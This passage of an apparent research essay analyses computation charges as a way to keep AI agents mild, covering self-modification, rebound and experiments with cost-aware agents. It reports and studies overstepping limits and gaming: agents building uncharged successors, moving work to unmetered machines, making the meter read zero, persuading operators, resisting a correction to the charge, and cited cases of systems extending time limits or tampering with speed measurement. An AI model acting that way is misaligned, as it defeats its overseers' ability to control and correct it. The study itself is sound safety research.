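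That limit probably won't preserve mildness, because today's chips use far more than the minimum, which leaves plenty of room for rebound before an agent reaches it. Reversible computers would have no such minimum. A charge also doesn't cap total use, and the Pareto agent would use more negentropy overall as each plan came to need less.

The designer would also have to decide whose negentropy to count. If the meter covered only the agent's own hardware, the agent could again reduce its charge by using other machines. If it covered the whole world, nearly all the losses would come from sources other than the agent's thinking, such as sunlight, weather and human activity. The agent could then reduce its charge by interfering with those.

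## Whether the charge survives self-modification

In the cases of rebound, the agent rewrote its search code but not its utility function. An agent that can rewrite its search code can probably rewrite its utility function too. It may also be able to build a successor that carries on its work without the charge. It would use its current utility function to choose among these options, so the charge lasts only if that function ranks the uncharged versions lower.

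### Approving of a design and refusing any other

A design is reflectively consistent if an agent with that design approves of keeping it. Reflective stability is stricter. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry *reflective stability*, an agent is stable in some respect if it will only build successors, or become versions of itself, that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer with a fixed threshold has a reflectively consistent design because it approves of building another satisficer. But the design isn't reflectively stable, because the satisficer also approves of building a maximizer that it expects to reach the threshold. An agent that values only paperclips builds only agents that value paperclips, so that value is stable.

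A charged agent can keep the charge and still lose its mildness. This can happen through rebound, or because the agent leaves the hard searching to a successor that the charge doesn't cover.

### Why an agent might keep the charge

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates a stable preference with the usual example, a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he expects he would murder people if he took it, and he doesn't want people to be murdered.

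The same reasoning can lead an agent to keep a charge. On average, the agent in Kinniment's model that is charged 0.08 for each plan it examines settles on a plan worth 0.8 and is charged 0.2 for the search, which leaves it with 0.6. If it deleted the charge from its utility function, it would keep searching until it ran out of time, say after 100 plans, and the best of those would be worth 0.99 on average. But the agent judges this edit by its present utility function, which still includes a charge of 8 for the 100 plans. It therefore values the result at −7.01 and keeps the charge.

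In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment suggests that her design might be "reflectively stable by default" because her agent is a maximizer and so, unlike a satisficer or a quantilizer, has no special way of choosing to discard. (A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes.) The contrast is sharper with satisficers. *Mild optimization* credits quantilizers with some progress towards stability because, unlike satisficers, they aren't indifferent to rewriting themselves as maximizers. Kinniment limited her suggestion to the search model, where the full charge always applies to every plan.

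Wanting to keep a preference isn't enough to keep it. Arbital adds that the agent needs either the skill to change itself without losing the preference or the caution to leave itself alone until it has that skill. Caution takes computation, and the agent is charged for it. Suppose a rewrite would save the agent 7 units of utility but has a 1% chance of removing the charge by accident, which the agent counts as a loss of 500 units. The charge for a check that would catch and correct the mistake is 3 units, and the check prevents an average loss of 5, so the agent runs it. If the chance of a mistake were 0.1%, the check would prevent an average loss of only 0.5. The agent would then skip the check and risk losing the charge, and it would do the same at the next rewrite.

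A charge can also be stable at the wrong level. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* describes properties that can take several values, each of which an agent would want to keep if it had it. The size of the charge is one of these properties. After the first rewrite in the rebound example, the designer may want to raise the charge to bring the agent's threshold back down to 0.6. The agent now gets 0.8 per search after subtracting the charge. Under the higher charge, it would accept plans worth 0.8 on average after examining an average of 2.5. By its present charge, it values that result at only 0.75, so it has a reason, worth 0.05 per search, to resist the correction.

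### When rational agents keep their utility functions

Omohundro argued that most goal-seeking systems would protect their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. They compared three kinds of agent.

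A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. For example, suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to return 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Making that change is optimal for a hedonistic agent.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts that future as though changes to itself wouldn't affect its later actions. It is indifferent to whether it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

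A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how the changed version would act. It leaves the bug alone, because a version of itself that was satisfied with every position would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

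A hedonistic agent would delete a computation charge at once, since the charge only lowers its score. An ignorant agent might lose the charge during an unrelated rewrite. A realistic agent seems likely to keep it, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover a charged agent, because it assumes that utility doesn't depend on self-modifications. Under that assumption, two policies that take the same actions get the same utility, even if one needs 10,000 operations per task and the other 2,000. Everitt and colleagues mention rewrites that save computation as a reason not to punish self-modification in general, but such rewrites don't raise utility in their model. With a charge, the policy that needs fewer operations scores higher, so the agent has a reason to switch to it.

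The reasoning behind the theorem carries over to a realistic agent, which won't choose a change that its current utility function, including the charge for computation, ranks below staying as it is. But its later versions may behave differently from the first, because some changes are now improvements.

Everitt and colleagues also point out in a footnote that their result shows the agent won't change its utility function, but not that it won't tamper with the information the function takes as input. The chess agent could alter the chessboard program to report a win. Similarly, a charged agent could preserve its utility function and make the meter read zero. If the function depends on the meter's reading rather than the computation itself, the agent counts this as a success.

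### Whose computation the charge covers

A commenter on Kinniment's post asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the charge, since it wants only itself, not its children, to think efficiently. In the search model, the agent's incentive to do so depends on whether the charge covers the copy's computation. If it does, the agent values the copy's work at −7.01 per search. If the charge covers only the agent's own computation, the agent values the same work at 0.99 per search, 0.39 more than it gets from doing the search itself. If the agent loses 39 units by building the copy, it recovers them after 100 searches.

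This agent doesn't edit its utility function. The copy is an improvement according to that function, so the case for stability gives the agent no reason not to build it. The charge would still apply to the original agent, but that agent would no longer be doing the work.

Kinniment thought a good charge would be very hard to specify, because it should cover the thinking an agent delegates and the thinking its successors do, but not all future human thinking. Penalties for having too much impact on the world have a similar weakness. An agent can undermine them by building subagents, as Armstrong (2020) explained in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

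A designer could extend the charge to every program the agent starts, but the agent could then persuade a person to start one. Extending the charge to all computation that would not have happened without the agent would cover this case but create other problems. The agent would be charged if it wrote a useful report that led a thousand readers to run their own calculations, and it would need a good deal of computation just to predict this. The commenter thought a charge covering every agent the first one creates or helps create would be hard to build and might limit what the system could do, but might also be safe.

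### Building a maximizer to save effort

According to *Mild optimization*, stability under self-modification seems to be the key subproblem for mild agents in general. A mild agent might build another AI to do its work because building one takes only limited effort, as intelligent people do when they get lazy. The second AI could then optimize without limit. A similar problem can arise within a single agent, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranking option is as easy as taking any good one.

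Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) applies the argument to satisficers. His example is an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten. A maximizer in its place would do at least as well by expected utility, because it always takes the best action and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the plan for making the paperclips is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer can reach its target more easily by becoming a maximizer, which then works out the plan.

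Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that the change is itself an action that meets the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not meet it. Another commenter gave an example in which it doesn't. A satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. It knows that it would accept the nine, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. If it rewrote itself as a maximizer, it would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the threshold. A satisficer that could commit to a strategy in advance would refuse the nine without rewriting itself, but it would then already be acting like a maximizer.

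Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to a charged agent, because the argument relies on a rule that accepts anything above a threshold. A charged agent compares totals instead, both when it searches and when it considers a rewrite. If the charge covers its successors, a successor that searches through 100 plans is a bad choice.

However, hard optimization doesn't always take much computation. Suppose a shop's profit at a price of x is x(10 − x). A line of calculus gives the best price as exactly 5, while trying prices one at a time takes longer and may only come close. On problems like this, a charge favours the exact method. A device that pursues a target may also need hardly any computation once it is set up. *Mild optimization* mentions the thermostat, which keeps part of the environment at a chosen temperature, as a possible example of adding optimization pressure while stopping far short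 of building a new agent. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that larger devices of this sort might keep running unsupervised after the agent that built them was satisfied. A charged agent could finish its work, switch itself off to save computation, and leave such a device running.

### Charges that come from outside

The argument for stability covers only what is in the agent's utility function. An operator's charge is outside it, so a realistic agent that keeps its own goals has no reason to keep the charge. If the charge is 0.2 units per search and the agent has 1,000 searches ahead, escaping it gains the agent 200 units, even if it examines no more plans per search than before. If it then examines 100 plans per search, the gain rises to 390. The agent might move its work to another machine, alter the meter (experimenters have seen agents tamper with time limits), or persuade the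 operator to lower the charge. Demski's *Understanding Trust* includes persuasion among the dangers. It argues that designers of a highly capable system must ensure both that it starts out with the right properties and that it has no motive to remove its safeguards by modifying itself or manipulating people.

A penalty for computation that applied only during training leaves the agent with a habit of halting early, which it may have no reason to keep. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar habit, exploration. Designers often make a learning agent try actions that look inferior so that it learns more about the world. These actions typically lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It could drop the habit of halting early for the same reason if its utility function gave no credit for halting.

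An outside charge can still last, even though the agent's values do nothing to preserve it, if the agent would lose more by escaping it than it would save. That depends on how secure the meter is and how much work the agent has ahead.

### Trimming the utility function

Before each draw on computation, the agent has to estimate how much it will use, and making the estimate uses more. Omohundro expected agents to guard their utility functions, but he allowed an exception for a system with so few resources that storing the function takes up a large part of them. Such a system might discard the parts of the function it was unlikely to need. He considered this very risky, because a change in circumstances could make those parts important again. A charge can put an agent in a similar position even on a large computer, because it penalizes evaluating the function.

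Deleting the charge outright would be a bad choice by the agent's present standards, but the agent could replace the calculation with a shortcut. As long as the charge per plan is 0.08, the threshold is 0.6, so the agent can store the instruction "stop at 0.6" and skip the estimates. If an estimate takes a tenth of a unit of computation, the shortcut saves 0.0025 per search without changing the agent's choices. The agent might then delete the charge, which it no longer uses. That would make it a satisficer with a fixed threshold, the design Armstrong's argument applies to.

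A realistic agent would foresee this and keep the charge if the expected loss were greater than the saving. But estimating the loss also takes computation, so the agent may reasonably settle for a rough guess. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues is little help here because it covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later version may still act badly in situations that the agent's plans rule out. An agent could therefore drop the charge in those situations without any expected loss, and if somebody then interfered with its plans, it might end up in one of them with no charge.

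### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model of Everitt and colleagues and gave the agent small imperfections. The most troubling kind is the ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices may fall short of the best expected utility by up to ε. It gets between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discounts each later step by a further factor γ, so the most it can ever expect is 1/(1 − γ). They proved that by step t, an agent that can modify itself may have lost as much as

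min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

compared with returning to its original policy, and that some agents come close to this limit.

In the proof, the agent initially counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ. An initial tolerance of ε therefore permits a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, which grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.027 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. After about 917 steps it reaches 100, which is all the utility the agent could have had.

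These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent deteriorates. If an agent instead optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, the ability to modify itself doesn't increase the most it can lose.

A charged agent deliberately settles for a plan worth 0.8 on average when better ones exist, but that is no reason to apply the theorem about ε-optimizers to it. The theorem defines error by the agent's own utility function. With the charge included, stopping is the best choice, so the error is zero. The theorem also excludes the charged agent by assuming that the utility function ignores self-modifications and that the agent stands outside the world, where its thinking uses no resources.

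The danger remains, because discounting shrinks the present value of distant losses whether or not those assumptions hold. Suppose a rewrite contains a flaw that will reduce a charged agent's utility by 100 units in 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the agent values this loss today at about 0.004 units. If the charge is 0.01 per unit of computation, preventing the loss isn't worth even half a unit of computation, so the agent doesn't look for the flaw. An uncharged agent would have no reason to skip the check, so the charge leads the agent to make the sort of small error that can grow.

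If the agent didn't discount the future, it would count the loss in full and could justify using up to 10,000 units of computation to prevent it. A designer could therefore protect the charge by making the agent more patient. But a more patient agent also has more reason to invest in efficiency, which makes it less mild in another way.

The operator could also screen every change with an automatic gate that accepts only the good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can accept every update that improves a program and reject all the rest. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the present program scores 0. A proposed update runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if not. The gate is wrong either way. A gate that decides partly at random also fails, even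 if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

A gate that limits how many candidate rewrites it considers and how long it runs each one can work reliably, but only as judged by a score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raised this limited score and lowered the true one. Similarly, a gate that ran each new version of a charged agent on 1,000 test tasks would pass a version that began sending its work to an unmetered machine on task 1,001. A stricter gate could reject every change it couldn't prove safe, much as a Gödel machine does, but it would then reject many changes that really would save computation.

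### Real savings and shifted costs

Besides making efficiency investments, an agent can reduce what the meter records by using resources the meter doesn't count. In principle, the two differ in whether they reduce the total resources used to do the work, on and off the meter. The table applies this test to invented cases in which each task takes 10,000 operations and the meter counts only the agent's own operations from the moment it is switched on. A stored answer takes 100 operations to look up, and storing it uses memory worth 500.

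| What the agent does | Change on the meter | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 1,000 answers in unmetered memory and reuses 40 | −396,000 | +104,000 |
| Stores 1,000 answers and reuses 100 | −990,000 | −490,000 |
| Makes a 1,000,000-operation rewrite before metering starts, then does 50 tasks | −400,000 | +600,000 |
| Makes the same rewrite, then does 1,000 tasks | −8,000,000 | −7,000,000 |
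| Passes one question to another model, which uses 30,000 operations | −9,800 | +20,200 |
| Passes one question to a specialist model, which uses 2,000 | −9,800 | −7,800 |
| Gives one task to an uncharged successor that searches 40 times as long | −10,000 | +390,000 |

A cache can reduce computation, but if its memory is unmetered, the agent would store any answer with the slightest chance of being useful. Charging for memory at the same rate as computation would give the agent a reason to be selective.

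Work done before metering starts can reduce total computation if enough tasks follow. The rewrite still breaks even at 125 tasks when all computation is counted, though it reduces metered computation from the first task. If the developers trained the system for a million operations before releasing it, the agent didn't decide to use them, and charging for them afterwards wouldn't change anything. If an earlier version of the agent chose to work hard before its operator switched on the meter, the charge gave it an incentive to do so.

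When the agent passes a question to another model, the meter counts only the 200 operations it took to ask. The agent would therefore pass the question on whether the other model was more efficient or used three times as many operations as the agent would. Charging the agent for the other model's operations too would give it a reason to consult only the more efficient specialist. This is practical when the other model's provider reports how many operations the model used, but not when the agent asks a person.

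The uncharged successor in the table saves no computation. It examines 100 plans where the agent would have examined 2.5, and the agent's meter records none of them. A successor with better code and the same charge could actually reduce computation, so a ban on successors would also rule out some legitimate improvements.

A real saving isn't necessarily safe, because of rebound. If an agent's utility function covered all the costs in the right-hand column, the agent would have no reason to make the four changes that increase them, but it would still want to make the other three.

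### How far mildness protects the charge

Kinniment didn't expect anyone to specify a charge without loopholes, but she argued that even a flawed one might make evasion less likely. Suppose the agent could avoid the charge by delegating its computation. At the first step it hasn't delegated anything yet, so its thinking is still charged, and it takes the first good enough action it finds. If the standard is low and many ordinary actions meet it, the agent will probably choose one of them before it finds the loophole. She gave the same reply to the commenter who asked about an uncharged copy.

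In the search model, the charge gives some protection by shortening the agent's searches. Suppose one plan in 2,500 is an escape from the charge. At a charge of 0.08 per plan, the agent examines 2.5 plans on average, so about 0.1% of its searches end in an escape. An agent that examined 100 plans each time would find an escape in about 4% of its searches.

Kinniment's own caveat is that the protection has to work every time. After a full escape, the agent no longer pays to think, so it goes back to maximizing and stays that way. If the chance of escape is 0.1% at each step, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 steps is

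1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000 to keep the total risk below 1% over the same period. Kinniment saw only a few ways to keep the total risk low: a very small chance per step, a limited number of steps, or some further technique to preserve the mildness. In this example, a limit of 10 steps would keep the risk at about 1%.

The 63% figure also applies only if the agent isn't looking for an escape. If it knows that one plan in 2,500 is an escape, it can expect to find one for a charge of 200. With 100 searches ahead, an uncharged successor would gain it only 39 units, so it has no reason to look. With 1,000 ahead, the gain would be about 390, and looking becomes worthwhile. As with an efficiency investment, the charge deters looking only while the workload is small. A capable agent might not even need to search at random, since delegation is a fairly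 obvious way to avoid the charge.

A partial escape from the charge makes later escapes more likely. Kinniment warned that a small reduction in the charge makes the agent less mild, which puts more pressure on the remaining loopholes and could lead to a sudden change from mild behaviour to maximizing. If the agent avoids the charge on three quarters of its computation, the charge per plan falls to 0.02. The agent then examines five plans per search, and its chance of accidentally finding a full escape doubles to 0.2%.

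Investing in efficiency has the same effect, even if the agent never sets out to avoid the charge. After both rewrites in the rebound example, the agent is charged 0.005 per plan and examines 10 plans per search, so about 0.4% of its searches end in an escape. Over 1,000 searches, the chance that it loses the charge altogether rises from 63% to about 98%.

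## What experiments with computation costs have shown

So far, the agents charged for computation have mostly been hypothetical. A full test of the theory would charge a real agent for its computation, let it choose whether to pay a one-time cost to reduce later charges, and measure whether it then pursued its goal more or less mildly. Researchers have run experiments that cover parts of this test.

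### Atari agents that pay for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) included a charge for computation in an agent's reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their motivating example is a solar panel that turns to follow the sun. The energy its controller uses to compute never reaches the grid, so the reward should be the energy gathered minus the energy used for computing.

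The experiments used 46 Atari games to compare a new agent, Compute DQN, with DQN, a standard game-playing agent that looks at the screen and picks a joystick action 12 times a second. Compute DQN also picks how long to hold each action, for one, two, four or eight twelfths of a second, so it can make as few as 1.5 decisions a second. Each decision reduces its reward by a charge c, and holding an action adds no further charge. Making one decision instead of eight saves 7c, which is worthwhile if the coarser control loses less reward than that.

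The researchers set c for each game by dividing the total reward of a fully trained DQN agent by the number of decisions it had made. Subtracting c for each decision would therefore have reduced DQN's total to zero. An agent could finish above zero only by deciding less often or playing better.

Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions a second, less than a third of DQN's rate, and scored higher in 75% of the games. The largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, in DemonAttack. Both agents made 40 million decisions in training, but Compute DQN held its actions for longer, so it trained on between 262 million and 1.3 billion frames, depending on the game, while DQN trained on 200 million. The extra frames may explain some of the higher scores, although the games where Compute DQN reduced its decision rate most weren't consistently the ones where scores improved most.

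A designer could have cut most of the same computation by fixing how often the agent makes decisions. When Orenstein and colleagues fixed DQN at four decisions a second, it averaged 202% of a human player's score over 44 games. Compute DQN, which chooses when to make decisions, averaged 225% and scored higher in 61% of the games. Letting the agent choose seems to help because it can time its decisions. In Pong, Compute DQN made more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer after hitting it. In Breakout, it made more as the ball sped up and fewer while the ball was trapped behind the bricks.

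Early in training, the agent's decision rate in Breakout and Asterix fell sharply. It hadn't yet learned to score, so the easiest way to reduce its losses was to make fewer decisions. As it improved, it began deciding more often again, because the reward from its decisions now exceeded the penalty for making them. An agent can therefore use more computation as it gets better at a task, even if the penalty per decision stays the same.

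The researchers also varied the charge per decision from a tenth of c to ten times c in three games. As the charge fell, the agent made more decisions, approaching 12 a second at the lowest charges. Rebound depends on this response. The total charge must still have been lower at the lowest setting than at the highest, because the decision rate could rise at most eightfold while the charge per decision fell a hundredfold.

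In these experiments, the experimenters could change the charge for computation, but the agent could not. Each decision ran the same network at the same charge, and the agent couldn't accept a one-time charge to reduce later ones. It is hard to tell whether the agent became milder, because it thought less often but still pursued the highest score it could get. High charges reduced its scores in Breakout and Asterix, but it played Pong well with very few decisions, so even a high charge need not limit what an agent achieves.

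### Scoring a rewrite by what it costs to run

Coding agents can do what the Atari agent could not, because they are programs and can edit programs. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built one called SICA. It consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding code that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory. In each round, the best version so far studies the results of earlier versions and writes a modified one, which the researchers' system then tests. The system ranks the versions by

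U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 · (1 − time/300 s),

where the score is between 0 and 1, and cost and time are measured per problem and capped at $10 and 300 seconds. Running out of time halves U. Under this formula, saving $1 a problem counts for as much as raising the score by 5 percentage points, and so does saving 30 seconds.

Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on 50 real software problems rose from 17% to a best of 53%. Its average cost across all the tests fell from $1.91 to $1.70 a problem, and its average time fell from 130 seconds to 115. If the four test sets count equally and the timeout penalty is ignored, these savings account for about a fifth of the improvement in U. Some of the savings may be due to chance, since the average cost varied between $1.58 and $2.70 between rounds.

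The number of tokens SICA processed per problem rose over the same period, from about 240,000 to 300,000. An agent charged a fixed rate per token would have paid 25% more after the changes, while one charged the actual dollar cost would have paid 11% less.

Some of SICA's edits were ordinary investments in efficiency. The first version could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, so SICA wrote tools that replace just the relevant lines. In the ninth round it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. But U left out the cost of making these improvements. The whole run cost about $7,000. At a saving of 21 cents a problem, it would take about 33,000 problems to recover that, ignoring any value from the higher success rate.

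SICA also had no choice about whether to rewrite itself, because the procedure required a new version every round. The formula only selected among finished versions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model wanted to save money. Robeyns and colleagues also didn't find that the agent reliably chose worthwhile changes. In some runs it fixated on ideas such as caching open files, and its later suggestions were worse as a result.

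An agent penalised for using computation can still rewrite itself to use more. *PACE* (2026) describes small language models that revise their own problem-solving programs, with a penalty for versions that use more computation without a proportionate gain in accuracy. One of the resulting programs used an estimated 3.6 times as many tokens per question as the original. It sampled several answers and checked further only when necessary, which improved accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

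Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessPro*, had more success in reducing costs. Their system proposes changes to a harness and selects among them by both pass rate and cost in dollars. With GPT-5.5, its most performance-focused harnesses passed 2.0 percentage points more tasks on average than those from a method that optimized for success alone, and cost 26.1% less per task. The new harnesses used each task's description to set a reasoning budget, then pushed the agent to stop exploring and finish, somewhat like the stopping rule in Kinniment's model. However, the system did not accept a lower pass rate in validation to save computation, and discarded any harness that scored below the original.

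### Savings that the designers made

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report that another self-rewriting coding agent needed 517 processor-hours for 800 test evaluations, while an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, needed 1,231, or 2.38 times as many. The researchers designed this saving themselves. Earlier systems created a new version and then tested it before moving on, while theirs runs both kinds of job at once and gives each processor new work as soon as it is free. This reduces the computation used to search for better agents, not the computation those agents use afterwards, and the search ranks agents only by the tasks they solve.

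An agent version's test score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do. On 60 software tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's way of judging versions and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers also judged each version by its descendants' results. An agent that chose rewrites by their immediate score could therefore reject one that would have made later rewrites better, much as an agent that counts only the saving on its next task never invests in later savings.

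*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tests a method that uses about two-thirds of its budget, 6,144 evaluations, to learn which kinds of edit tend to help. This leaves enough to try only 24 edits in the main search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection method, given the same total budget without this preparation, tries 144 or 176. With GPT-4o on one set of programming problems, the prepared search produced agents that solved 87.0%, compared with 85.1% for the Huxley-Gödel method, a difference small enough to be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were 86.6% and 86.5%. The preparation roughly made up for trying fewer edits, but the researchers, not the agent, chose to do it, and they capped evaluations rather than charging for them.

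Designers have also had language models do work before questions arrive. *Sleep-time Compute* reports that this cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5 when there were ten questions about the same material. The calculation assumes that a token produced while someone is waiting costs ten times as much as one produced earlier. If preparation takes 10,000 tokens and saves 500 on each question, it breaks even after two questions at those prices, but after 20 if all tokens cost the same. An agent charged more for tokens produced while someone is waiting would therefore have reason to prepare even when doing so increased its total computation.

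*Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that stores an agent's plans and adapts them to similar tasks. It cut costs by 50.31% and waiting time by 27.28% on average, while keeping 96.61% of the best performance. Because performance fell slightly, the comparison isn't quite between computations of the same quality. As with sleep-time compute, the researchers built the cache, and the agent didn't have to weigh the cost of filling it against the work ahead.

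### What self-improvement itself costs

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that agents used to improve themselves (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) as well as the tokens they used on their tasks. They tested agents with two language models on two sets of tasks, 105 in software repositories and 89 at a computer's command line, making four settings in all. An agent could learn only from tasks it had already finished.

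In every setting, three elaborate methods used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks, from 1.1 to 3.9 times as many. One of these methods, *RRSI* (2026), takes token use into account when it compares harnesses. Over the four settings, it used about 957 million tokens on the tasks and another 1,771 million on improving itself. An agent that never changed used 932 million on the same tasks.

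Between 75% and 94% of these methods' improvement cost went to verifying changes, mostly by rerunning old tasks to see whether a new version was better. Writing the changes cost far less. In some methods, much of the cost also went to changes that no later task used. Such changes accounted for 53% of the improvement cost for Meta-Harness, which searches for better harness code.

Meta-Harness used far more computation to improve an agent than the improvement saved. On the command-line tasks with the DeepSeek model, it used 578 million tokens on improvement, and the improved agent used 1.4 million fewer tokens on the 89 tasks. At that rate, and with no further changes, the agent would need to do about 36,000 tasks to save as many tokens as the improvement used. The saving is less than 1% of the tokens used on the tasks, so it might not continue. The agent's accuracy did rise, from 69.7% to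 77.5%.

The method that required the least computation worked better. After every four tasks, the agent looked at its recent failures and, if there were any, revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens to consult on later tasks. On the repository tasks with GPT-6 Luna, writing the notes took 0.4 million tokens, and the agent used 23 million fewer on the tasks themselves. At that average rate, the savings would offset the tokens spent writing notes after about two tasks. In the other three settings, total token use rose by 1% to 16%, although accuracy improved in all four.

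*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, recommends judging a new harness that uses fewer tokens per task by how many queries it must handle before the savings make up for the computation used to find it. If the new harness solves more tasks but uses as much computation per task as the old one, or more, the survey recommends comparing it with the old harness given the same total computation budget, for example to make several attempts at each task.

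The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied followed fixed procedures for updating and did not decide whether an update was worth its cost. The researchers say they did not test a policy that forecasts the costs and then chooses whether to update.

### When efficiency is the assignment

An AI system can find savings when people ask it to. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, gave a research AI the goal of making a coding agent use fewer tokens. It started from 152 possible directions, tested changes in more than 3,000 runs, and ended with four that worked. On 51 new tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting harness used 49.0% fewer tokens than the original harness, Pi, and kept 93.7% of its average score. With Opus 5, a model the search hadn't used, it used 44.7% fewer tokens and kept 94.3% of the score.

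One of the four changes adds a break-even calculation that runs while the agent works. The agent sends a growing record of its actions to the language model with every request. Shortening the record makes later requests cheaper, but the shortened version costs extra the first time because the provider hasn't stored it yet. After each step in its plan, the system estimates how many requests remain and shortens the record if the expected saving exceeds the extra cost. Suppose the extra cost is 30 cents and each later request saves 2 cents. With three steps left at four requests each, the saving would be only 24 cents, so the agent should leave the record alone. If an earlier shortening hasn't yet saved as much as it cost, the system adds the difference to the extra cost in the next calculation.

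This comes closest to an agent making its own efficiency investments. However, the rule is part of the harness, and the agent's goal includes no charge that would lead it to invent the rule. The research AI that developed the rule was assigned to save tokens, so its success shows ability rather than an instrumental incentive. The same is true of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Robeyns and colleagues write that its developers set it to improve computing infrastructure, among other things, and that the results may speed up the training of the language model AlphaEvolve itself uses.

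Liu and colleagues hope that a cheaper harness will let the next round of research cover more ideas and test runs for the same money, and so find a still cheaper harness. They present this as a long-term vision and haven't demonstrated it. It would be a deliberate form of rebound, since the savings would go into more search.

Agents may keep their computation costs low without being told to. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the instructions for revising the harness mentioned neither cost nor caching. The original harness only added to the end of the agent's record, which let the provider reuse more than 90% of the input from storage. One revised harness shortened long records but still kept that share at about 90%. An experiment on computation charges would therefore need a comparison group of uncharged agents, because a saving alone would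 not show that the charge caused it.

### Changing the clock

An AI system under time pressure can sometimes change the time limit or the way time is measured instead of working faster. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, an automated machine-learning research system, had run into a time limit on its experiments and edited the code to extend it. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described a model that was supposed to speed up a program and instead tampered with how the program's speed was measured.

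The first system had a cap and the second had a speed target, but neither was charged for computation. Still, both cases show that an AI system may alter a measurement within its reach, as an agent would by making its meter read zero. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their measures before the search began and keeping them outside the research AI's control.

### The missing experiment

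None of these studies combined all the parts of a full test.

| Study | Did the agent face a charge? | Could it pay once to save later? | Who chose the saving? | Did it become milder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orenstein and colleagues | Yes, in its reward | No | The agent | Unclear |
| Robeyns and colleagues | Only in the ranking of versions | Yes, but the ranking ignored the payment | The agent, in compulsory rounds | Not measured |
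| Wang and colleagues | No | No | The designers | Not measured |
| *Sleep-time Compute* | No | Yes | The designers | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, the researchers counted costs afterwards | Yes | The agent, under fixed procedures | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | No, but a research AI had efficiency as its goal | Yes | The research AI | Not measured |

The smallest step towards a full test would be to give Compute DQN one more action. For a one-time charge of 300c, it could switch to a faster network that plays equally well and reduces the charge for each later decision from c to c/4. The savings would equal the 300c charge after 400 decisions, which is just under two minutes of play at 3.6 decisions a second. The agent would need to know how much of the game was left. If the theory is right, the agent would learn to switch early in long games and not at all in short ones,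 and after switching it would decide more often.

A coding agent would allow a fuller test, because it could write the faster code itself. The experimenters would tell it how many tasks remained and charge it at the same rate for working and for rewriting. They would include some tasks that need a fixed amount of computation. On those, whether the agent rewrites its code should depend on the number of tasks left and not on the price, because a higher price raises the cost of rewriting and the savings from it in the same proportion.

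Other tasks should let the agent decide how long to search, as in Kinniment's model. There the price does matter. With a price of p per unit of computation, a rewrite that cuts the computation for each plan from eight units to two gains the agent 2√p per search. If the rewrite takes 150 units, it costs 150p, so the break-even number of searches is

150p / (2√p) = 75√p.

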